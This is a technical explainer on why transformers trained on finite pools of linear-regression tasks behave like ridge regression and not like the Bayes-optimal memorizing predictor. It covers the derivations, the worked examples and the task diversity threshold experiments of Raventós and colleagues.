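# Finite task pools in in-context regression: why transformers depart from the Bayes-optimal memorizing predictor and behave like ridge regression

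## What does it mean to train a transformer on a fixed pool of regression tasks?

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to solve a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. For example, a language model that reads "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" and continues with "dog" has translated a word using two examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, described this ability and typically used 10 to 100 examples per prompt.

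In the example, the model may be working out a rule it has not seen before, or it may be recognizing a task from its training data and carrying it out as before. The GPT-3 team deliberately chose terms that cover both possibilities. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints the passage and adds that practitioners often use the term for cases where a model appears to learn something new. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart in ordinary text, because nobody can list the tasks in a web-sized corpus. In linear regression, a researcher can write each task as a vector and count the tasks.

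### Regression inside a prompt

Each task is a linear regression problem defined by a weight vector $w$ of $D$ numbers. An input $x$ is also a list of $D$ numbers, and its label is $y = w^\top x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. In ordinary regression, one estimates $w$ from pairs of $x$ and $y$. In the in-context version, the prompt contains these pairs followed by a new input, and the model has to predict the new label. The model therefore acts as a learning algorithm, since it takes in a small dataset and returns predictions. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) notes that ordinary least squares is also an in-context learner in this sense. The transformer differs in that it acquires its algorithm by training on a great many prompts rather than being programmed with it.

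A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of vectors and returns one output vector for each position. Each layer has two parts. The first, called attention, gives every position a weighted average of information from positions in the sequence, with weights that depend on the content of those positions. The second processes each position separately. In the transformers in this report, each output depends only on its own position and earlier ones.

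*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) feeds regression data to a transformer by encoding each input as a vector of length $D+1$ with a zero in front, and each label as a vector of the same length with the label in front and zeros behind. Inputs and labels alternate, so $K$ pairs fill $2K$ positions. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the same encoding and takes the model's prediction of $y_k$ from the first number of the output at the position of $x_k$.

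Language models train by predicting the next word, and these models train by predicting the next label. The penalty is the squared error, averaged over all $K$ labels of the sequence:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{k-1},y_{k-1},x_k)-y_k\big)^2\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model's prediction and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all sequences that the training procedure could generate. One pass through the model solves $K$ regression problems with the same $w$, the first with no examples and the last with $K-1$. When $D=8$, the model makes its first eight predictions with fewer examples than unknown weights, so no method could determine $w$ from the examples alone. Carroll and colleagues consider it an important design choice to score every position. Many regression methods converge on the same answer given enough examples, so the differences between them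 show up at the early positions.

### Drawing the pool

The fixed-pool setup comes from *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023).

1. Draw $M$ weight vectors from the standard Gaussian distribution in $D$ dimensions. Do this once and keep the result. These $M$ vectors are the task pool.
2. For each training sequence, pick one vector from the pool, all with equal probability.
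3. Draw $K$ fresh inputs from a standard Gaussian and $K$ fresh noise values, and compute the labels.
4. Let the model predict each label from the pairs before it, and adjust its weights to reduce the squared error.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until training ends. The sequence does not include a task label, so the model can infer $w$ only from the pairs.

Their standard setting was $D=8$, $K=16$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$. The main model had 8 layers and trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, for a total of 128 million sequences. The number of sequences per task depends on the pool size $M$, which many papers call task diversity. Each task gets about two million sequences in a pool of 64 tasks, 125,000 in a pool of 1,024, and about 3,900 in a pool of 32,768. Later groups changed some of these numbers. Carroll and colleagues, for example, kept $D$ and $K$ but halved the noise variance to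 0.125 and trained a wider, two-layer model on about 154 million sequences.

In this setting, memorizing means learning the $M$ weight vectors in the pool, rather than storing individual training examples. Every training step generates a new batch, so the model never sees a sequence twice, as Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) note in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* The training loss therefore measures how well the model predicts on new sequences from pool tasks. A model whose loss stays above the lowest possible value has underfitted its training distribution, however many tasks it can solve outside the pool.

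### Two tests and the best score on each

Raventós and colleagues test a trained model on pool tasks, where $w$ is drawn from the same $M$ vectors as in training, and on new tasks, where $w$ is drawn afresh from the Gaussian that produced the pool. Both tests use new inputs and noise. On new tasks with $D=8$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, a model that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 8.25. A model that knew $w$ exactly would have an expected squared error of 0.25, because it could not predict the noise in the next label from the prompt.

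The lowest score a model can reach lies between those values, and we can calculate it exactly with Bayesian statistics. A prior is the set of probabilities a predictor assigns to the possible tasks before it sees any examples. Each example shifts probability toward the tasks that fit it, and the updated probabilities are the posterior. The posterior mean is the average of all possible weight vectors, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability.

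Take a one-dimensional case with only two possible slopes, 1 and 3, and suppose that the examples have left the first with a probability of 90 percent. The posterior mean is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.2$, a slope that neither task has. It is nevertheless the best answer under squared error. For the input $x=1$, and leaving aside the noise, which adds the same amount to every guess, a guess of 1 has an expected error of 0.4 and a guess of 1.2 has one of 0.36. The reason is general. For any guess $c$,

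$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-c)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(y) + \left(\mathbb{E}[y]-c\right)^2$$

and only the second term depends on the guess, so the mean of $y$ is the best choice. Akyürek and colleagues and Raventós and colleagues both extend the argument to whole prompts: a predictor that gives the mean of $y$, conditional on the prompt, for every possible prompt has the lowest average loss. Since the noise averages to zero, that prediction is simply the posterior mean of $w$ applied to the new input.

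The best predictor therefore depends on the prior, which differs between the two tests. For pool tasks, the right prior gives each of the $M$ weight vectors probability $1/M$, and the posterior mean is the memorizing predictor, known as dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error). For new tasks, the right prior is the Gaussian over all weight vectors, and the posterior mean is the ridge predictor, which uses ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). Both predictors have exact formulas.

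The setting is useful because researchers know the lowest possible loss on each test before training starts and can compare each of the transformer's predictions with those of two known algorithms, ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, dMMSE. The transformer's distance to either algorithm is the mean squared difference between its predictions and the algorithm's.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat regression as one case of learning a finite mixture of tasks. They run the same comparison on a classification problem and on a game of guessing which balls an urn contains. Training on synthetic tasks from a chosen prior is also used in practice. TabPFN, a transformer for small data tables, is trained this way, and Aswadi and colleagues describe it as the state of the art in its field as of July 2026.

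### When every sequence has a new task

Before 2023, researchers mostly studied an unlimited supply of tasks, drawing a new $w$ for every sequence. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless regression in 20 dimensions, using 32 million different weight vectors. Its error closely followed that of least squares at every number of examples. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples, where least squares recovers $w$ exactly, and 0.0006 with 40.

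Garg and colleagues computed that even the best match among all 32 million training vectors would have left an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times larger than the model's. The model therefore had to be computing an answer from the examples rather than looking up a similar vector from training.

Akyürek and colleagues then asked which algorithm such a model resembles, using problems in 8 dimensions. Without label noise, a large transformer's predictions were close to those of least squares and clearly further from those of nearest-neighbour averaging or a single step of gradient descent. This held even with fewer than eight examples, when many weight vectors fit the data perfectly and least squares picks the shortest one. With label noise, the closest match was ridge regression. For each combination of noise and weight-vector spread the researchers tried, the ridge penalty that best described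 the transformer was the one Bayesian theory prescribes. In the noiseless experiments, a one-layer transformer was closest to a single gradient step, though not very close, and models with two to four layers were closer to ridge regression than to least squares, which was optimal there.

These experiments could not show whether a transformer is biased toward general methods over memorized ones, because the two tests are identical when the supply of tasks is unlimited. The Gaussian prior is then also correct in training, so a model that minimizes its training loss will learn ridge regression even without such a bias.

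Garg and colleagues took a first step beyond this by drawing all training tasks from a fixed set of weight vectors. With 1,000 vectors, the model already showed some in-context learning of new functions, and with 10,000 its error came close to that of a model trained without this restriction. Choosing the best of those 10,000 vectors would have given an error of about 0.5. Raventós and colleagues made pool size their main variable and compared the results with the best predictor for each test.

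### The puzzle

With a finite pool, the best predictor differs between the two tests. Ridge regression does not use the fact that only $M$ weight vectors occur, and a predictor that does can always do better on pool tasks. This advantage shrinks as $M$ grows, because a larger pool more closely approximates the Gaussian it was drawn from. But Carroll and colleagues point out that at every finite $M$ a model can lower its expected training loss by specializing in the pool. With a large enough network, unlimited training data and perfect optimization, a transformer trained on a pool would match the memorizing predictor.

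Raventós and colleagues found that transformers come close to this ideal when the pool is small. With large finite pools, the models' predictions were close to those of ridge regression instead. Their training loss was higher as a result, but they could solve new tasks. They did so even at pool sizes where dMMSE still did badly on new tasks, so the models were not just computing dMMSE on a pool dense enough to make the two predictors nearly equal.

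Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call generalization to tasks outside the pool "rather paradoxical". The predictor that minimizes the training loss uses every prompt to infer which pool task generated it, even when the true task is outside the pool. Every training sequence comes from a pool task, so the training loss does not directly penalize errors on new tasks. Ridge regression also does well on pool tasks, but a model could do better.

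Wurgaft and colleagues ask why a model would settle on an underfitting solution when memorizing gives a lower loss, and why, at some pool sizes, a model first behaves like ridge regression and later switches to the memorizing predictor. They also ask why a network that misses the optimum does so in this particular way. If a network lacks the room to store 30,000 vectors, that would explain why it misses the optimum, but it does not by itself explain why the network ends up so close to ridge regression, the predictor that is optimal for the Gaussian the pool was drawn from.

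## What are the memorizing and ridge predictors, and where do they disagree?

Turnbull and Simon point out that the memorizing predictor and ridge regression are both posterior means that differ only in their priors. Both model a label as $w^\top x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

### The posterior mean and the excess loss

Let $S$ be a prompt with $n$ example pairs and a new input $x$, and let $y$ be the label to predict. Write $f^*(S)$ for the mean of $y$ given $S$, which is the best prediction under squared error. Averaging the variance formula for a single guess over all prompts gives the expected loss of any predictor $f$:

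$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(S)-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(S)-f^*(S))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(S)-y)^2\big].$$

The last term does not depend on $f$, so the excess loss of any predictor is its mean squared distance from $f^*$.

On pool tasks $f^*$ is dMMSE, so a transformer's distance to dMMSE equals its loss minus the minimum possible loss. On new tasks the same holds for its distance to ridge. Raventós and colleagues divide losses and distances by $D$, so with $D=8$ their plotted values are one eighth of the raw squared errors.

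The best prediction is $f^*(S) = \hat w^\top x$, where $\hat w$ is the posterior mean of $w$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\hat w = \frac{\int w\, p(w)\, L(w)\, dw}{\int p(w)\, L(w)\, dw}, \qquad L(w) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - w^\top x_j)^2\Big).$$

Here $p(w)$ is the prior, and the likelihood $L(w)$ measures how well $w$ fits the example pairs. The inputs do not depend on $w$, so their probabilities cancel from the numerator and denominator, and the new input $x$ carries no information about $w$.

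### The two formulas

For the pool, the prior puts probability $1/M$ on each vector $w_1,\dots,w_M$. The integrals become sums, the factor $1/M$ cancels, and the result is dMMSE:

$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m w_m, \qquad p_m = \frac{L(w_m)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M} L(w_l)}.$$

The memorizing predictor averages the pool vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. At $\sigma^2=0.25$, a pool vector whose squared errors add up to 1 more than another's gets only $e^{-2}$, or about 14 percent, of the other's weight. The weights come from a softmax, which divides each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. Standard attention layers also use a softmax to compute their weights.

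For new tasks, the prior is the standard Gaussian, with density proportional to $\exp(-\lVert w\rVert^2/2)$. Put the $n$ inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $\mathbf y$. The posterior is then proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(\lVert \mathbf y - Xw\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2\big)\Big).$$

The exponent is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is itself Gaussian, and its mean is the point where the expression in the inner brackets is smallest. That expression is the ordinary sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, which is what ridge regression minimizes. Setting its gradient to zero gives $(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)w = X^\top \mathbf y$, so

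$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf y.$$

The penalty equals the noise variance because the prior has variance 1 in every direction. Noisier labels therefore lead to a larger penalty, which pulls the estimate closer to zero. The formula also depends on the prior being Gaussian. When Raventós and colleagues drew a pool from a Laplace distribution instead, they used a transformer trained on unlimited tasks to approximate the best predictor on new tasks.

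With no examples in the prompt, dMMSE returns the mean of the pool and ridge returns zero. With examples, both use the prompt only through $X^\top X$ and $X^\top\mathbf y$. This is obvious for ridge. For dMMSE, the sum of squared errors of $w_m$ is

$$\mathbf y^\top \mathbf y - 2w_m^\top X^\top \mathbf y + w_m^\top X^\top X w_m,$$

and the first term is the same for every pool vector, so it cancels from the weights. With $D=8$, the two summaries come to 44 distinct numbers, however long the prompt is. Turnbull and Simon use this shared structure to expand both predictors as polynomials in the prompt. The difference between the predictors therefore lies in what they do with those numbers. Ridge only has to solve a system of linear equations, while dMMSE needs all $M$ pool vectors.

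The same pairing exists outside regression. In the urn game that Wurgaft and colleagues study, a task is an urn with its own mix of colours, and the model predicts the next ball. The memorizing predictor averages the colour mixes of the training urns, weighting each urn by how probable it makes the balls drawn so far. The generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each colour and predicts the resulting frequencies. If 4 of 10 balls were red and there are three colours, it gives red a probability of $5/13$.

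### A worked example with three pool tasks

In an example with $D=1$, each task is a single slope. Let $\sigma^2=0.25$ and let the pool be $\{-1,\ 0.5,\ 2\}$. The prompt comes from a new task with slope 1.2, and its first pair is $x=1$, $y=1.2$. The squared errors of the three pool slopes are 4.84, 0.49 and 0.64, so their likelihoods, proportional to $\exp(-\text{error}/2\sigma^2)$, are about 0.00006, 0.375 and 0.278. The slope $-1$ gets almost no weight, and the other two get weights of 0.57 and 0.43. The dMMSE estimate is about 1.14, while ridge gives $1.2/(1+0.25)=0.96$.

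With one pair, dMMSE is closer to the true slope, because the truth happens to lie between two pool slopes that fit almost equally well. Repeating the same pair changes this:

| Pairs | Weight on 0.5 | Weight on 2 | dMMSE estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
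| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 1.19 |

Each pair multiplies the odds of 0.5 against 2 by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, so after ten pairs dMMSE's estimate is close to 0.5. Every pair after the first makes that estimate worse, while ridge's estimate keeps getting closer to 1.2.

Ten identical pairs sharpen the weights as much as one pair with a tenth of the noise variance. As the noise variance goes to zero, dMMSE picks the pool vector with the smallest squared error, and *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) uses this form.

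The labels in the example have no noise, unlike those in a real prompt. With noise of variance 0.25, ten pairs at $x=1$ would favour the slope 2 over 0.5 in about 38 percent of prompts, because the true slope, 1.2, is almost halfway between them. In about three quarters of prompts, one of the two slopes would have at least 95 percent of the weight, and the memorizing predictor's estimate would be far from 1.2.

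In more dimensions, with standard Gaussian inputs, a pool vector $w_m$ has an expected squared error of $\lVert w_m-w\rVert^2+\sigma^2$ on each example from a task $w$. With enough examples, dMMSE therefore converges to the pool vector nearest to the true task. This is correct if the task is in the pool, but for a new task, dMMSE's squared error in estimating $w$ approaches the squared distance to the nearest pool vector instead of zero. Raventós and colleagues also tested a version with a blurred prior, which can return estimates away from the pool vectors.

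### Why dMMSE does better on pool tasks, and where

On pool tasks, ridge's excess loss is the mean squared difference between its predictions and dMMSE's. For the first prediction, with no examples, dMMSE uses the pool mean $\bar w$ and ridge uses zero, so ridge's expected squared error is higher by exactly $\lVert\bar w\rVert^2$. The mean of $M$ random Gaussian vectors is almost surely nonzero, so ridge's excess loss is positive at every finite $M$. The squared length of $\bar w$ averages $D/M$, which for $D=8$ is 0.125 in a pool of 64 and 0.0005 in a pool of 16,384.

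The gap can become much larger after a few examples. With four inputs in eight dimensions, the ridge estimate is a combination of those inputs, so it is zero in the four directions they do not cover. On a typical task this adds 4 to the expected squared error, for a total of about 4.5, including the 0.25 of unavoidable noise. Knowing the pool removes most of the uncertainty in those four directions if few of its vectors fit the examples, because a vector that fits also gives the values there.

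As examples accumulate, the inputs cover every direction and the prior matters less. Carroll and colleagues note that on a pool task, the memorizing and ridge estimates both converge to the true weight vector. They expect the two to differ most when there are no more examples than dimensions. In their experiments, the loss varied most with pool size over the first five predictions.

On new tasks, by contrast, the two predictors can be close at the start of the prompt and far apart at the end, as in the example with three slopes. This happens because additional examples concentrate dMMSE's weight on a pool vector that is not the true task.

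### What happens as the pool grows

If we divide the numerator and denominator of the dMMSE formula by $M$, each becomes an average over $M$ independent draws from the Gaussian. By the law of large numbers, these averages approach the integrals that define the Gaussian posterior mean, which is the ridge estimate. So for any fixed prompt, the dMMSE estimate converges to the ridge estimate as $M$ grows, with probability one over the draw of the pool.

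The pool size $M$ that dMMSE needs to match ridge depends on the prompt. dMMSE estimates an average over the posterior by reweighting samples from the prior, a method called importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions the number of samples needed is roughly $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$, where the KL divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Their result covers estimates whose weights are divided by their sum, as in dMMSE. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) identifies lower noise, a wider prior and higher dimension as changes that move the posterior further from the prior. Longer prompts have the same effect, so a pool can be large enough for dMMSE to match ridge after three examples and much too small after ten.

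### How much a prompt reveals about its task

When the weights and noise are Gaussian, the average KL divergence, taken over the possible tasks and noise for given inputs, has a simple formula. It is the information that the labels carry about $w$, and *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) proves it in a general form. For a standard Gaussian prior, and measured in bits, it is

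$$I = \tfrac12 \log_2 \det\!\big(I_D + X^\top X/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $I_D$ is the identity matrix. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidate tasks that a prompt can tell apart.

The table applies this formula to $D=8$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, averaged over Gaussian inputs. These are rough calculations made for this report, not published results. The third column converts the bits into a pool size, $2^I$. The last column gives ridge's expected squared error on a typical task, including the noise.

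| Example pairs | Information in bits | Equivalent pool size | Ridge's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 5 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 27 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 540 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 14.3 | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 55,000 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 18.0 | 270,000 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 21.7 | 3 million | 0.55 |

The 16 pairs in a sequence together carry about 22 bits of information, but the last prediction can use only the first 15 pairs. The amount of information varies by a few bits from prompt to prompt, so the pool sizes are only order-of-magnitude limits.

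Identifying one task in a pool of $M$ takes $\log_2 M$ bits. For a pool of 16,384 tasks this is 14 bits, which a prompt supplies after about seven pairs. After four pairs about five bits are still missing, so roughly 30 pool tasks fit about as well as the true one, and their average is usually close to the ridge estimate. After ten pairs the prompt has supplied four more bits than needed, and in most prompts from pool tasks dMMSE gives much weight only to the true task. In those prompts its expected error is close to 0.25, compared with 1.1 for ridge.

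The same count suggests that the two predictors differ most on pool tasks at about the point where the prompt first identifies the task. Before that point dMMSE still averages over many candidates, and after it ridge catches up. Identifying a task in a pool of 64 takes 6 bits, which two or three pairs provide, while a pool of 1,024 takes 10 bits, or between four and five pairs. For all three pool sizes this happens before the eighth pair, which fits Carroll and colleagues' remark that the predictors differ most when examples are scarce.

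A pool of 16,384 tasks is still sparse in eight dimensions. By another rough estimate, the pool vector nearest to a typical new task is at a squared distance of about 1. Ridge's squared error in estimating $w$ after 15 pairs is about 0.3. So at this pool size, dMMSE still does clearly worse than ridge on new tasks, though it does better on pool tasks.

dMMSE converges to ridge much more slowly in higher dimensions. Raventós and colleagues raised $D$ from 8 to 32 with pools of $2^{20}$ tasks and a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, and dMMSE moved steadily further from ridge on new tasks. One reason is that, by the information formula, 32 pairs at $D=32$ carry about 64 bits, compared with about 16 bits for eight pairs at $D=8$. For dMMSE to match ridge on these 32-pair prompts, the pool would need something like $2^{64}$ tasks.

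In eight dimensions, identifying a task from even a pool of $2^{20}$ takes only 20 bits, less than the 21.7 bits the prompt provides by the last prediction. A model that knew a pool of 16,384 or 32,768 tasks could therefore achieve a lower training loss than ridge. Most of the gain would come from predictions after the first six or seven pairs, once the prompt contains enough information to identify the task.

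## What did transformers trained on pools of different sizes do?

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, Raventós and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each of a series of pools, the largest with $2^{20}$ (about a million) tasks, and compared every model with dMMSE and ridge. An earlier workshop version, *The Effects of Pretraining Task Diversity on In-Context Learning of Ridge Regression*, had already reported that models change from dMMSE to ridge as the pool grows. The conference paper also measured how a model changes when it trains on more data from the same pool, which is the basis for the task diversity threshold.

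### The model and the measurements

The main eight-layer model was a small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It represented each position with 128 numbers and had two attention heads, which are attention computations that run in parallel, in each layer. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, rose steadily during the first half of training and fell during the second half. The researchers tried three learning rates and kept the largest one at which training was stable, which was nearly always 0.001.

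For each trained model, they measured the loss, the distance to dMMSE and the distance to ridge on both pool tasks and new tasks. The distance to ridge on pool tasks shows whether a model behaves like ridge even where ridge is not the best predictor.

### Performance as the pool grows

Transformers trained on pools of up to about $2^6 = 64$ tasks had a loss on pool tasks close to the lowest possible, which dMMSE achieves, but they did much worse than ridge on new tasks.

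With larger pools, the model's loss moved away from dMMSE's and toward ridge's on both tests. The model did much better than dMMSE on new tasks but worse on pool tasks, which means it had not fully minimized its training loss.

The memorizing predictor, dMMSE, also approaches ridge as the pool grows, but the transformer did so at much smaller pool sizes. At $2^{15}$ tasks, the transformer matched ridge on new tasks, while dMMSE, whose estimate settles near the closest task vector in the pool, was still clearly worse.

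All these models trained on the same number of sequences, so each task got fewer sequences as the pool grew, down to about 120 in a pool of $2^{20}$. A model might therefore fail to match dMMSE on a large pool only because it has not seen each task often enough. Raventós and colleagues could test this by training on more sequences without adding tasks.

### More data from the same pool

They expected more data to move models trained on any pool size toward dMMSE, because only dMMSE minimizes the training loss and more sequences per task give the model more evidence about each pool vector. The model's distance to dMMSE on pool tasks should shrink, and the model should become less like ridge.

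They raised the batch size from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024 but kept the number of steps at 500,000, so the data doubled each time. As expected, the models' predictions on pool tasks came closer to those of dMMSE for pools of up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, and their distance to ridge grew on both tests for pools of between $2^{10}$ and $2^{14}$ tasks.

With pools of $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks or more, training on more data instead brought the model's predictions closer to ridge regression, on both pool tasks and new tasks. A model that trained longer on the same 32,768 weight vectors got better at problems with weight vectors it had never seen.

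Raventós and colleagues define the task diversity threshold as the pool size at which the effect of more training data on the distance to ridge reverses. They plot this distance on new tasks against pool size, with one curve for each amount of training data. Below the threshold, models trained on more data are further from ridge, and above it they are closer. The curves cross at the threshold, which lies between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ for the main model. Because the distance to ridge on new tasks is also the excess loss there, extra training hurts performance on new tasks below the threshold and helps above it.

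The table shows how many sequences each task received at each batch size, rounded, and which way the models moved.

| Pool size | Per task, batch 256 | Per task, batch 512 | Per task, batch 1,024 | Distance to ridge on new tasks, with more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{10}$ | 125,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 | grows |
| $2^{12}$ | 31,300 | 62,500 | 125,000 | grows |
| $2^{14}$ | 7,800 | 15,600 | 31,300 | grows |
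| $2^{15}$ | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,600 | shrinks |
| $2^{16}$ | 1,950 | 3,900 | 7,800 | shrinks |

Increasing the number of sequences per task from 7,800 to 15,600 moved the model away from ridge regression when the pool had $2^{14}$ tasks, but toward it when the pool had $2^{15}$. The direction therefore depends on more than the number of sequences per task.

A model can get closer to ridge and to dMMSE at the same time. If a model approximates ridge with some error, then as that error shrinks, its predictions usually come closer to both predictors and its training loss falls. The loss levels off at ridge's loss, which is higher than dMMSE's. More training can thus make a model more like ridge without ever raising the training loss.

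### Batch size, steps and sequences

A larger batch also makes the weight updates less noisy, because each update averages over more sequences. To check that the reversal did not depend on this, Raventós and colleagues kept the batch size at 256 and doubled the number of steps to one million. This had nearly the same effect as doubling the batch size, and the curves crossed between the same two pool sizes. Because training with a larger batch was faster than training for more steps, they used batches of 256 and 512 at 500,000 steps to locate the threshold in their other experiments.

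In another control, they varied the batch size and the number of training steps but kept the total data fixed at 128 million sequences. One model trained for a million steps on batches of 128, one for 500,000 steps on batches of 256, and one for 250,000 steps on batches of 512. At every pool size, the three models had the same distances to dMMSE and to ridge on both tests. Within this range, the final behaviour depended on the amount of data and not separately on the number of weight updates.

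Raventós and colleagues describe the number of sequences per task as the key quantity. Within a single pool, this number rises in proportion to the total number of sequences, so the control cannot separate the two.

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), a group of minor tasks shared a tenth of the training data, so adding tasks normally left less data for each. As tasks were added, the model changed from retrieving memorized tasks to a different way of inferring them. When the researchers kept each minor task's share of the data fixed, the model continued to retrieve memorized tasks at every pool size they tried, up to 256 minor tasks. They concluded that the shrinking data per task, not the number of tasks, caused the change.

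This is consistent with the regression results below the threshold, where more data per task moved models toward dMMSE. It does not explain why that effect reversed at $2^{15}$ tasks, and 256 tasks are too few to test whether the effect would also reverse in that setting.

### Why they inferred a sharp transition

With a fixed amount of data, models shift gradually from dMMSE to ridge as the pool grows. With more data the shift becomes steeper, because models below the threshold move away from ridge and models above it move closer. If this continued without limit, models just below the threshold would match dMMSE and models just above it would match ridge. Raventós and colleagues therefore inferred a phase transition, an abrupt change of algorithm at a particular pool size, in the limit of unlimited data per task.

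The inference assumes that, as the data grow, models keep moving in the same direction and the threshold stays where it is. The evidence for the main model covers a fourfold increase in data. The pool sizes were powers of two, so the experiment locates the threshold only to within a factor of two. A threshold that grew with the fourth root of the amount of data would have risen by about 40 percent during the fourfold increase, so it could have stayed between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ throughout. But it would eventually exceed any finite pool size if the data kept growing.

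dMMSE has a lower training loss than ridge, so if a transformer settled permanently on ridge, something other than a lack of data would have to explain it. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training and the network losing its ability to change as possible reasons, but their preliminary analysis did not settle the question.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) describes a different limit in an exactly solvable model whose tasks are topics that generate documents. Above a threshold number of topics, the model first learns the general solution and keeps it for a period that grows with the number of topics, then switches to a solution specialized to the training topics. If transformers trained on regression behaved this way, the crossing between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ would depend on how much data the researchers used, and more data would move it to larger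 pools. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller model for up to two million steps and took the results as evidence against this, but researchers still disagree about whether ridge-like models eventually stop behaving like ridge regression.

### Tasks between two pool tasks

Raventós and colleagues also looked at how performance changes as a task moves away from the pool. They took two pool vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$ and generated prompts from a series of tasks between them:

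$$w_\alpha = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert + \lVert w_j\rVert}{2}\cdot\frac{\alpha w_i + (1-\alpha)w_j}{\lVert \alpha w_i + (1-\alpha)w_j\rVert}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The task points in the direction of $w_i$ at $\alpha=1$, in the direction of $w_j$ at $\alpha=0$, and midway between them at $\alpha=\tfrac12$. The first factor gives every task on the path the average length of the two pool vectors. Without it, tasks in the middle would be too short, and their small labels would be easier to predict. Two random vectors in eight dimensions are typically close to perpendicular, so their plain average is about 30 percent shorter than either, and the average of two nearly opposite vectors is close to zero.

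For two perpendicular vectors of typical length, the midpoint is at a squared distance of about 4.7 from each. It is therefore a new task, far from both of the pool tasks that define it. The researchers averaged the loss at each $\alpha$ over many pairs of pool vectors and tested three pool sizes:

- **$2^5$ tasks (32).** The model's loss matched that of dMMSE along the whole path. In the middle, both did worse than ridge.
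- **$2^{10}$ tasks (1,024).** In the middle, the model did better than dMMSE but not as well as ridge.
- **$2^{15}$ tasks (32,768).** The model did as well as ridge even in the middle, where dMMSE still did worse.

With $2^{15}$ tasks, the pool usually contains a vector closer to the midpoint than either end point, typically at a squared distance of about 0.9. Even with a pool this dense, dMMSE could not match ridge, so the transformer's success in the middle of the path cannot come from picking a nearby pool task.

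### Closeness to ridge and direction of change

With a pool of $2^{10}$ tasks, far below the threshold, a transformer can do much better than dMMSE on new tasks. The abstract of the 2023 paper states that below the threshold the transformer "cannot solve unseen regression tasks", which is too strong for pools of this size. A model's closeness to ridge after a given amount of training grows gradually with pool size above about 64 tasks. The threshold, which concerns how the model changes with more data, lies at a pool size more than 200 times larger.

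Between those two pool sizes, a model solves new tasks better than dMMSE does, but it gets worse at them as it trains on more data. This fits a model that is approaching dMMSE but hasn't trained on enough data to reach it. Above the threshold, the same explanation would require the model to first become more like ridge and only later move toward dMMSE.

Later papers do not always define the threshold the same way. Carroll and colleagues base theirs on which predictor a model resembles at the end of training. Their two-layer models resembled dMMSE for pools of up to 128 tasks and ridge for pools of 362 or more, and models trained on 182 or 256 tasks fell in between. Their threshold is about 64 times smaller than that of Raventós and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things, so this does not show that their models differ by that factor. The threshold based on direction of change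 also depends on the model's size, the penalty on large network weights and the dimension $D$. For the main model, it stayed between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ when the pool was drawn from a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian.

Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed the change in closeness for regression with $D=8$ and $K=32$, as well as in their urn and classification settings. They varied the pool size and the number of training steps together and gave every model a score based on its distances $d$ to the two predictors:

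$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(\text{model, ridge})-d(\text{model, dMMSE})}{d(\text{ridge, dMMSE})}\right).$$

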